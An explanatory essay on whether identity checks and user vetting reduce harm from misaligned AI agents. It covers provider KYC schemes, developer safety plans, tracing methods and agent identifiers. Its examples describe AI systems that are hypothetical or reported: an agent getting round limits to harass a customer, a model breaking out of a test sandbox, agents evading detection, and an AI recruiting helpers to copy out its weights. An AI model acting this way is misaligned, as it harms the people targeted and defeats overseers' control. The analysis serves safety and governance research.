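# Whether user vetting and know-your-customer rules retain value against misaligned AI

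## What identity checks and licences for AI users do, and what misaligned AI changes

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, judge how risky they are, keep records and watch for suspicious activity. They come from banking, where they are meant to keep out money launderers, financiers of terrorism and people under sanctions. The journalist Scott Nover writes in *Banking rules are coming to AI* that the United States government began monitoring the illicit use of banks with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and that the Patriot Act made banks build more thorough programmes for identifying customers after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

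In the 2020s governments and policy researchers began to propose similar measures for AI, and by late 2026 two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking some of their customers for passports. A company that knows its customers has some chance of refusing a capable AI system to somebody who wants to break into a hospital's computers. The reasoning is less clear when the danger is the AI system itself. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims or uses means that its developer, deployer and user did not want, can do harm while working for a customer with a clean record and decent intentions. Whether knowing who the customer is helps at all in that case is still disputed.

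### Know your customer, in four steps

Banks' practice comes down to four steps, and each rests on an assumption about the customer.

1. Identify. The bank asks for a passport or a company's registration papers and checks that they are genuine and belong to whoever presents them. It assumes that this person, or this firm, will decide what happens in the account.
2. Assess the risk. The bank asks what the account is for and where the money will come from, and sorts customers into those who need little attention and those who need a lot. It assumes that facts about customers predict what they will do.
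3. Monitor. The bank compares what happens in the account with what it would expect from such a customer. A florist who pays in large sums of cash every day in February may have had a good Valentine's week; one who does it all year will attract questions. The assumption here is that odd activity is a clue to the customer's purposes.
4. Report. If the questions get no good answer, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities. It assumes that there is a suspect, and that investigating the suspect is the way to stop the harm.

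BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has described how the steps might apply to companies that sell access to AI models with dangerous skills, for instance in synthetic biology or cyberattack. The company would verify customers from an uploaded ID or a photograph, and ask for their intended use and evidence that they handle risky capabilities responsibly. It would then define what counts as suspicious for each customer, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report anything alarming to law enforcement. In BlueDot Impact's example, a genuine security firm may ask the model to find security holes in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them, but an unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same help. BlueDot Impact also describes a version in which the firms that rent out computing power run such checks on AI developers.

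The illustration suits KYC because the two requests could be worded identically and differ only in who is asking and why. It is also a case of misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. BlueDot Impact's account of user checks deals only with this kind of harm.

A bank can treat transactions as evidence about people because a person moves the money, and even a thief who has taken over an account has a purpose. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps with little supervision. An account used to run an agent is different, because the agent may make hundreds of choices that the customer never sees between the instruction and the result.

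This weakens some of the four assumptions more than others. The customer no longer decides everything that happens under the account. A clean history may predict the customer's behaviour very well but hardly predict the agent's at all. A provider that monitors for unusual activity may still catch it, even though the activity may reveal nothing about the customer's purposes. There is still a person to contact when activity is reported, but a police investigation may be the wrong response where a phone call would be enough.

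### Checks, vetting and licences

Debates about AI access tend to conflate identity checks with user vetting, which is broader. An identity check confirms only that customers are the people or firms they say they are, so a fraudster with a valid passport would pass. User vetting covers any decision about access that is based on who the user is. It includes identity checks, background checks, sanctions lists and the schemes under which companies open restricted functions to approved users.

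A licence is permission that depends on meeting conditions, such as training, supervision or insurance. Candidates for a driving licence, for example, earn it by showing that they can drive, and the examiner checks their papers only to make sure the right person gets the card. Licensing deals largely with people who mean no harm but might do some anyway, which is a reason to treat it separately from the other two when discussing harm that no user wanted.

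### One agent and the people around it

Suppose the owner of an online garden furniture shop sets an AI agent to win back customers who have not ordered for a year. For a week it sends polite emails with a discount code. Then it starts sending one former customer a dozen messages a day. It finds his new telephone number, writes to his employer about an invoice he had disputed, and tells him that all this will stop when he places an order.

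This event involves five parties. The developer trained the model that the agent runs on. The provider hosts the model and holds the customer account; this is often the developer, but other firms also host models. The deployer is the shop owner, who set the agent to work and allowed it to read the customer list, send email and search the web. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions. Here that is also the shop owner, but if her nephew runs the shop on Saturdays and instructs the agent, he is the user and she is still the deployer. The victim is the former customer, who has no account with any of the others, agreed to nothing, and may know only the shop's name.

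The chain is longer when a small business buys a ready-made sales agent from a software firm that built it on a large AI provider's model, as many would. The provider's customer is then the software firm. If the provider checks identities, it learns the name of the firm's director but has no record of the shop owner unless the firm passes on her details. She and the firm also share the deployer's role, since the firm decided some of what the agent can do before she switched it on.

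### Misuse, carelessness and misalignment

The man who receives the messages cannot tell from them how they came about. At least three histories would fit.

In one case, the shop owner is angry about a bad review the man left, so she tells the agent to harass him. This is misuse, because the agent does what she wants.

In another case, she uploaded the wrong file, which held the addresses of people who had asked the shop never to contact them again. She told the agent to write to everyone in it daily and to follow up through every channel it could find until they placed an order. The agent followed her instructions exactly. She did not want to harass anyone, but she carelessly sent the file without checking it or thinking about how her instructions would affect the recipients. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the AI.

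In the third case, the shop owner used the right list, set a limit of two emails per customer and ruled out telephone calls. The agent found a way round the limit to get more orders. Misalignment means behaviour like this, which neither the developer nor the shop owner wanted.

Real cases will often involve both misalignment and carelessness. Suppose she typed "do whatever it takes", gave the agent access to everything she had, and went on holiday. The harassment would still count as misalignment, because neither she nor the developer wanted it. But a sensible person would have set some limit and glanced at the outbox. Misalignment means that the harmful choice arose in the agent, and the people around it may still have been careless in guarding against that choice.

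The term "innocent user" therefore covers both the blameless owner who set careful limits and the owner on holiday, who was careless but not malicious, because neither intended nor foresaw the harm. Anyone designing a check has reason to separate them. A short course on supervising agents might have changed what the careless owner did, but it is hard to think of anything a provider could have asked the blameless owner beforehand that would have led it to expect trouble.

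An innocent user can also stop being innocent. Suppose the former customer complains on Tuesday morning, and the shop owner reads the complaint but leaves the agent running. She did not foresee the harm on Monday, but after reading the complaint she is knowingly letting it happen, even though the agent may be behaving exactly as it did the day before.

### The checks in force in late 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through its API, the interface developers use to build the models into their own software. *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025) quotes the company's stated reason, which was deliberate misuse: "a small minority of developers intentionally use the OpenAI APIs" in breach of its policies. OpenAI had recently announced that it would remove the accounts of users from China and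 North Korea whom it believed to be using its technology for surveillance and influence operations. It was also using the identity-checking firm Persona to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists.

The scheme has since widened. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page current in autumn 2026, the company may ask customers for verification before they can use certain products, features, models or programmes. For business verification, a firm supplies its legal name and address, official documents, a description of its activities or intended use and, on request, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may check these against official records and run "compliance or risk screening". For identity verification, an individual presents an original government ID and, if asked, a selfie.

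In 2025, OpenAI let one ID verify one organisation every 90 days. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants whom OpenAI turns down keep their existing access, so the check only restricts access beyond the basic service. OpenAI does not give reasons for these rules where it describes them.

Consumers face other checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for proof such as a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, for compliance and security reasons. ChatGPT also estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as conversation topics and times of use, and turns on protections for teenagers if it appears to. An adult can have these protections lifted by giving Persona a live selfie, an ID or both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Some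 places require an age check by law. In Italy, for example, users who miss the deadline can have their accounts deactivated, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

An age check is a poor identity record. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the shop owner had passed an age check, the provider would have learned little more than that she was an adult.

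Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added identity verification to its privacy policy in June 2026, effective July 8. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the revision applies to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform, and is meant to keep its services "safe and secure". PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* and other outlets reported that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, and privacy objections followed immediately. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) listed the company's purposes as administering accounts, enforcing its terms, and investigating fraud or security issues.

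The number of people affected is less clear than it first appeared. An Anthropic spokesperson said in June that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a broader requirement. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures. Individuals need a physical government ID and may need a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, which the June version of the page did not require. Persona holds the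 images, and Anthropic can consult the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

At the end of October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still not verifying everyone. It also reported that several holders of Russian passports had lost their accounts after submitting their documents, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the cause.

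Anthropic introduces its policy with the sentence "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." It says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. These purposes, like those in OpenAI's 2025 explanation, concern what customers do or what the company is legally required to do. Neither company offers its checks as a defence against a model that acts against its user's wishes, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing at that. But nobody can cite the existing schemes as evidence that checking users would help against such a model.

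Identity checks would barely slow the shop owner down. If she used a consumer subscription that nobody had flagged, she might never be asked to verify her identity. To use an advanced model through an API, she might have to submit a passport and her company's papers, but she would pass because everything she submitted would be true. Neither company's verification page includes a question about whether she knows how to supervise an agent.

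### Which benefits depend on what the user meant

The check may still have been useful, because the provider would now hold a verified name, and perhaps a business address, linked to the account under which the harassment took place. Some uses of that record require the named person to have meant harm, but others may not. The dispute over vetting and misaligned AI is largely about which benefits require that intent. An identity record or a licence might serve six purposes.

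- Screening: refusing access to people who are likely to cause harm. Of the six, this leans most heavily on the user's intent.
- Tracing: working back from a harmful act to the account it ran under and the person behind that account.
- Reaching the deployer: getting hold of someone who can switch the agent off while it is still sending messages.
- Imposing liability: making the deployer pay for harm that the deployer did not intend, and so giving deployers a reason to take care beforehand.
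- Securing competence: allowing people to run powerful agents only if they have the training, supervision or insurance to do it safely. This is work for a licence more than for an identity check.
- Obstructing the AI itself: an agent that tried to open an account or rent computing power of its own would have to get past the same request for a passport and a live face. In that case the AI is the customer, and there may be no user whose intentions could matter.

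## Screening users, and why it fails when the user means no harm

Doubts about whether screening helps against misaligned AI rest on a short argument.

1. Screening works by using facts about a person to predict harm.
2. When the harm comes from the AI's own aims or methods, facts about the person predict little.
3. So screening can reduce that kind of harm only by reducing how much people use AI.

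"The friction view" is a fair name for this position, which holds that the check slows everybody down without sorting the dangerous from the safe. It is a reconstruction that nobody seems to have defended in print in this form, although some developers' safety plans fit it well. Someone could accept all of it and still want verified names for tracing an incident or reaching a deployer.

### What a screen looks at

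Supporters' descriptions of screening bear out the first premise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes KYC for firms that rent out large amounts of computing power, defines it as a way to verify the "identity and intent of clients". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. It is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It suggests that before giving a user access to a model with dangerous skills, the developer could ask for a statement of intended use and a government ID. The developer could also look for the person on lists of known terrorists and in news reports, and read their past queries for signs that they would try to get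 round the safeguards.

Such facts help against misuse because a university post is harder to fake than a typed claim to be a vaccine researcher. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes using a check to guard one dangerous subject, biology. The developer would train its ordinary model without biology data, then offer a second model with knowledge of biology, available only to people who had submitted something like a passport.

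The second premise concerns harm that the user never wanted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later returns, shocked to find that it has created an illegal pyramid scheme. Suppose this user has a genuine passport, appears on no screening list and has a long history of ordinary queries. All of this would count in favour of giving the user access.

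### The arithmetic of an unrelated check

Let H be the event that an agent on a given account does some misaligned harm during the year. If H is independent of passing the check, then the chance that an account both passes and suffers H is P(H) × P(passed). Dividing by P(passed) gives

P(H | passed) = P(H).

An account that has passed screening is exactly as likely to produce an incident as one picked at random. The expected number of incidents among N applicants is N × P(passed) × P(H), so screening reduces the total only by the share of applicants it refuses.

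A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to malicious people. It introduces a check that refuses 60 of the malicious people and 5,000 honest ones, either by mistake or because they lack documents. If the malicious accounts are all equally harmful, misuse falls by 60%. The provider has turned away about 83 honest people for each malicious one, which might be worthwhile if the malicious ones wanted to build biological weapons.

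Suppose also that misaligned behaviour occurs on 1 account in 10,000 each year, regardless of who holds it. Before the check, the provider would expect 100 such incidents a year. The check refuses 5,060 people, which leaves 994,940 accounts and about 99.5 expected incidents. Refusing 5,060 people at random would also be expected to prevent about half an incident a year.

Even the half may be too high, because people whom one provider refuses can run the same sort of agent with another, and the incident then happens there instead. Shah and colleagues point out an equivalent problem for misuse, where an adversary can switch to a less secure system if only one developer adopts safeguards.

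None of this weakens the case for screening against misuse, which may become more valuable as alignment improves, because who the user is matters more when a model more reliably does what its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods could in principle avoid this.

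### Whether users' habits predict what their agents do

The result depends on the assumption of independence. Without it, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | passed) = P(H) × P(passed | H) / P(passed).

The fraction is the pass rate for accounts where trouble would occur, divided by the pass rate for all accounts. For misuse in the invented example, it is 0.4 divided by 0.995, or about 0.4, so the check cuts the risk per account by about 60%. For misaligned behaviour, the fraction is 1 or very near it, according to the friction view.

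A value of exactly 1 is hard to believe. "Make me lots of money" is a reckless instruction to give an agent that can act on its own, and a user who had added "legally, and show me the plan first" might have been spared the pyramid scheme. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) separates accidents from malicious use among the harms that users' prompts can lead to, and notes that alignment training makes models better at inferring what users leave out of their requests. A vaguer instruction therefore seems to give the model more chances to infer wrongly, though better training should reduce this added risk.

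Supervision probably matters too. Shah and colleagues recommend agents that clarify what the user wants, explain their plans and ask for approval before consequential actions, partly because this helps users monitor them. They think an attentive user might catch even an agent that is trying to hide its actions, provided it is not yet very good at hiding them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of technical safeguards and risk management, found that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plans before it acts. A user who approves every plan without reading it, or switches the confirmations off, gets little protection from this.

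These are reasons to expect a connection, but there seem to be no public figures comparing how often agents misbehave for careful and careless users. Providers might be able to produce some from their own logs, which record instructions, permissions and approvals.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the million accounts belong to careless users, and that misaligned behaviour ends in harm ten times as often for them as for everyone else. If there are still 100 incidents a year, careless users account for about 34 of them. A screen that recognised and refused half of the careless users would prevent about 17 incidents. Refusing the same number of people at random, 25,000, would prevent two or three.

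That is a large improvement, but it requires a screen that can detect carelessness. If careless people hold valid passports as often as careful people do, a passport check leaves the count at 99.5, however dangerous carelessness is. The objection to the second premise is therefore a better argument for testing competence than for checking documents.

A provider may learn more from a user's intended use than from their identity. The formulas above cover the chance of an incident but not its size, which depends heavily on what the agent can reach. A misaligned agent that can make one man miserable with a garden furniture shop's mailing list could kill people if it were connected to a hospital's prescribing system. Some providers already ask about intended use in their KYC schemes, as OpenAI does in its business verification. A provider could respond by withholding its agents from the riskiest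 settings or by requiring more safeguards there. Withholding them would still reduce harm by reducing use, as the friction view predicts, but the provider would choose which uses to give up.

The second premise also assumes that harm comes from either the user or the AI, but in some cases it will come from both. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights, the trained parameters that make it work, out of the developer's control. A provider that had kept malicious people off its service would have left such an AI with fewer possible accomplices. It is unclear how much that would help, because the AI might find accomplices elsewhere.

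The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, which he argues is useful neither technically nor for governance. People use today's AI systems as tools, but as the systems become agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something autonomously. This is a good reason to monitor what agents do without waiting to learn whether a person or the AI initiated it. It is a weaker reason to screen users, because a provider can try to refuse people who would give harmful orders, but there is no such person to refuse when an agent causes harm without being ordered to.

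### When the developer is the user

The friction view is strongest when there is no outside customer. Developers run agents on their own systems to train and test them and to get work done. The developer is then also the provider, the deployer and the user, so a KYC check would identify only the developer.

This kind of use has already led to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident involved an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxing (the isolation of the environments where models run), network access and permissions, and by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *OpenAI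 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Over the next two months OpenAI published more about what it does, or thinks developers should do, where there is no customer to check:

- OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in its models over the previous six months.
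- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.
- OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic. Probes read the model's internal activations, another model reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end.

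A developer can also vet its own staff. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) suggests background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access, among other measures against insider threats and well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research, developers should have controls that stop even their chief executives from bypassing internal rules on use. These are sensible precautions against people who might steal or misuse a model, but a background check doesn't help if an engineer with a spotless record starts a test and the model breaks out of it. The independence formula applies to employees as well as customers.

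Much of the most serious risk may lie inside AI companies. Anthropic considers the possibility that misaligned AI could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. In the near term, it expects this risk to come mostly from systems used extensively within major AI companies, because they could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about safety. Later, the risk might extend to AI used in governments and other high-stakes settings.

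Agents that customers use also remain a concern. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, the only stage with customers to screen, it guards against both misuse and misalignment.

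### Where developers put checks on users

The same division appears in the broader safety plans that leading developers published in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on severe risks, lists its safeguards in two columns, one for malicious users and one for a misaligned model. The table below compares it with the plans from Google DeepMind, Google and Anthropic.

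| Plan | Where vetting of users appears | Measures against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Under misuse: checks on identity and trustworthiness before access to dangerous capabilities | Better oversight during training; monitoring, sandboxing and access limits for the AI itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Under malicious users: "trust-based access" | Evidence that the model cannot act autonomously, or that it follows human values and instructions; oversight; restricted permissions |
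| Google, April 2026 | Under misuse: "user verification" | Limits on what the model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training, in addition to measures against large-scale misuse |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Under chemical and biological weapons: access controls for trusted users | Compartmentalisation, code review, capability tests, internal monitoring, evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive or sabotage |

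Shah and colleagues divide risks in this way because defences against bad people differ considerably from defences against bad AI. In misuse "the user is an adversary", while in misalignment "the AI is an adversary". Access control is used against both. The developer guards against misuse by deciding which people may reach the model, and against misalignment by treating the AI as an untrusted insider with its own identity and giving it the least access its task requires. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to read the internet but write only to a short list of sites.

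Anthropic's plan also uses vetting to give some users more access. The company's automated filters block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and trusted users can get exemptions. This makes sense when the concern is the user's purpose, since it lets a vetted biologist do legitimate work. But vetting the biologist gives no assurance about what the model might do on its own while working for them.

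Google bases its misuse thresholds on how much a model would help a person cause harm, and it requires the matching deployment safeguards only when it releases the model to outsiders. The lowest misalignment threshold depends instead on the model's own abilities. A model reaches it by understanding its situation and being able to evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. From that point, Google also assesses high-risk uses inside the company.

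Google's plan is a partial exception to the pattern. Its safeguards for misalignment come "in addition to measures for preventing large-scale misuse", which could include user verification. The plan probably calls for both because the same part covers models that can speed up AI research, which a malicious person might also want. Google does not explain how verifying users would restrain a misaligned model.

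OpenAI's division may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had praised the 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal deployment but criticised its safeguards against misalignment as inadequate.

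The plans suggest that none of the three companies relies on user checks to contain a misaligned model. This supports the friction view less than it may seem to. OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative, so it may not have rejected the safeguards it leaves out. The plans also concentrate on the gravest harms, which Shah and colleagues define as harms consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A shop's agent that hounds a former customer does far less harm than that, and the plans give little indication of how useful a check on the shop owner might be in such a case.

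## Tracing a harmful act back to an account and a person

Tracing begins after the harm, so nobody has to predict harm from a customer's passport or habits. It also works when the user is innocent. A provider's logs can lead to the garden furniture shop's account whether the owner ordered the harassment or knew nothing about it.

The former customer could easily trace the earlier messages to the shop because they came in its name. Suppose the agent also joins a local web forum under an invented name and posts that the customer cheats tradesmen. He has no idea who is writing. The forum's moderator can see the posts and perhaps an internet address, but nothing that points to a shop.

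### Five things to find out

Someone who wants to get from the forum posts to the shop owner has to establish five things:

1. The agent: the posts came from an AI agent and not from a spiteful neighbour.
2. The provider: a particular company hosts the model that the agent runs on.
3. The session: one continuous run of exchanges between an agent and the model, out of the many that the provider handles, produced the posts.
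4. The account: the session ran under a particular customer's account.
5. The person: a real person or firm stands behind the account.

An identity check improves only the last of these. The shop owner's passport doesn't help the moderator recognise machine-written abuse or a provider find the right session among millions.

The chance of completing the trace is the product of the chances at each step, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Taking the agent and the provider together,

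P(traced) = P(agent and provider) × P(session) × P(account) × P(person).

Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators identify the agent and its provider 60% of the time, the provider then finds the session 80% of the time, and the session leads to the right account 90% of the time. If half of the accounts carry a real name, investigators would trace the act to a real name in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 22%, of cases.

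If the provider introduces an identity check that raises the last figure to 0.95, the trace succeeds 41% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. Even a perfect check could not raise the success rate above 43%, the product of the first three figures. If the provider keeps no logs, P(session) is zero and the trace always fails, however good the check is.

The identity check is worth more when the other steps in tracing are reliable. If better tools raised the first figure from 0.6 to 0.9, the same check would lift the total from 32.4% to 61.6%, a gain of 29 percentage points instead of 19. If a government requires identity checks but not logs, investigators may have no way to link a harmful act to the account whose owner was checked.

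The early links are weak at present. Bengio and colleagues found that watermarks and similar marks can help trace AI-generated content, but that fairly simple processing can remove or forge them. A perfect watermark would show at most which model wrote a text, and thousands of customers may be using that model. An internet address may not reliably identify a particular running agent, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

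In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to evidence being split between the victim and the provider. The victim sees the harmful act but not the exchanges with the model behind it. The provider has a record of those exchanges, tied to an account, but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. They accept that investigators can already connect the two in individual cases with platform records, financial trails and court orders, but object that each case takes a separate investigation and that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them. The police might therefore do much better than 22% in a murder case, while abuse on a local forum may never be investigated.

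### Planting a signal for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, feeds the agent a distinctive signal on the victim's behalf, then asks providers to look for it in their logs. In the forum case, the moderator could do this if providers had agreed to accept the forum's requests.

The moderator sends the abusive poster a private message with a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the message to the model to decide on a reply, and the code enters the provider's log. The moderator notes when the agent read the message and sends every participating provider the code and a narrow time window around that moment. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window. The provider that finds the code uses its own records to link the session to an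 account.

A single match therefore shows that a model read the message, whose model it was, and which session and account were involved. The provider can warn the customer or restrict the account itself, or it can send the authority a ranked list of matches to investigate further. Nobody outside the provider sees unrelated customers' conversations. The protocol identifies only the account, though, and whether that account is linked to a real name depends on what the provider asked for when the customer signed up.

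The moderator has good reason to send the code in a private message. If it were posted in a public thread, it would also appear in the logs of any other AI system that read the thread, such as a neighbour's assistant asked to summarise the argument.

Some agents accept no messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next and leave the signal there. A wrong guess yields no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anybody. The authority doesn't always need a new signal, because any text long enough to be unique within the window will do. If the former customer had already sent the agent an angry reply, the authority could use that reply, provided the provider still had the logs. An agent that never reads anything its victims write is harder to trace this way.

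### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent. For agents that talk to people, they generated 200,000 artificial twelve-turn conversations. For agents that read websites, they planted signals in pages drawn from a sample of 10,000 real ones and compared the marked pages with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For hacking agents, they built fifteen practice websites, each with a hidden string of text for the agent to recover.

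When the deployer was not trying to avoid detection, the search recovered every exact code planted in a conversation or in the practice websites. The main risk was that ordinary software would strip out a code before it reached the model. When a language model first extracted the useful content from a web page, each visible code in the reported results still got through more than 60% of the time.

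Exact codes can fail because a speech-to-text program may transcribe them wrongly or a summary may omit them. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tried signals in the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. None is unusual by itself, so the authority secretly draws a random set from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions in which enough of the set appears. The table gives results for sets of five signals, of which three had to appear in a conversation and four in the other two settings.

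| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found when an evasive deployer did not know the list | Found when an evasive deployer knew the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The fall to 19.2% is severe, but with nine signals per conversation the method still found 84.7% of marked conversations when the deployer was equally well informed. Evasion also cut the share of hacking exercises that the agent completed, from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9% in separate runs. A deployer who knew everything except the secret draw could escape detection, but in one of the stricter settings it would lose about 84% of its ordinary conversations.

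The last two columns matter less when the user is innocent. The shop owner has no reason to hide and probably doesn't know that the agent is posting on the forum. A misaligned agent might have a reason to hide, but it can't respond to a message until the model receives it, and by then the message is in the log. An agent that had gained control of its own software might be able to do what an evasive deployer can. Chocron and colleagues tested evasive deployers but not evasive agents, so this remains open.

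False matches are the larger worry for innocent people. If 10,000 conversations are active in the window and only one is the right one, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches. A stricter rule, which plants nine signals and requires six of them for a match, had an error rate of 0.2%. That would leave about 20 wrong matches, but the rule found only 79% of the marked conversations.

The authority could repeat the search with fresh signals. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the 150 matches would remain, and the right conversation would match in both rounds about 93% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, because a long and varied conversation could match many different sets of signals by chance. Chocron and colleagues want someone to review the matches before the provider acts on them. If the deployer isn't hiding, an exact code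 avoids most of the problem.

These figures come from the researchers' own data, not a provider's live traffic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find, and the researchers did not control for length. In tests on up to 13,000 documents, the time needed to search for exact codes grew in proportion to the number of documents, which is encouraging, but a large provider would have far more to search.

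The protocol also relies on an honest provider that keeps logs tied to accounts, and it doesn't cover agents whose deployers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Identifiers that the agent carries

Another approach is to have agents identify themselves before anything goes wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. A customer account is too coarse for this because it doesn't distinguish between two agents that the same user is running.

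The identifier would include or link to information about the instance, which might cover the system's documentation, past incidents, and the identifiers of any other agents that the instance created or that created it. In high-stakes settings, that information might also include the user's verified identity from a KYC process, perhaps visible only to government authorities.

If the forum required such an identifier from any software that wanted to post, the moderator could read the provider and the session from the abusive posts. Nobody would have to plant a signal or ask a dozen companies to search their logs. However, every agent using the forum, even harmless ones, would have to carry identification, whereas Chocron and colleagues' search requires nothing from ordinary users until something has gone wrong.

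Chan and colleagues consider an agent that creates further agents to make scam calls, and conclude that identifiers might only save investigators time, since the police could ask internet companies to track addresses instead. They also warn that identifiers could mislead, because an attacker might attach somebody else's identifier to their own agent, or a user might lend one out. People who relied too heavily on identifiers could then accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves, so Chan and colleagues think an identifier should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. Even an identifier that doesn't include a name poses a privacy risk, because the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal its user.

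A misaligned agent that poses as a human on a forum under a false name is unlikely to volunteer its identifier, so the forum would have to restrict visitors who showed neither an identifier nor proof that they were human. Chan and colleagues suggest that services start with the activities where agents can do the most damage, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people, and that they limit agents without identifiers instead of shutting them out.

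Governments and standards bodies have since taken up the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which people should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to link agents' actions to their identities and to the people who authorised them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's work in October.

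NIST's first project would not help the forum because it concentrates on agents inside businesses, where the business controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Identifying agents is also a problem inside businesses. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Where several agents share a key, an outsider may be able to trace an act to the company, but the company may struggle to tell which agent was responsible or which employee started that agent.

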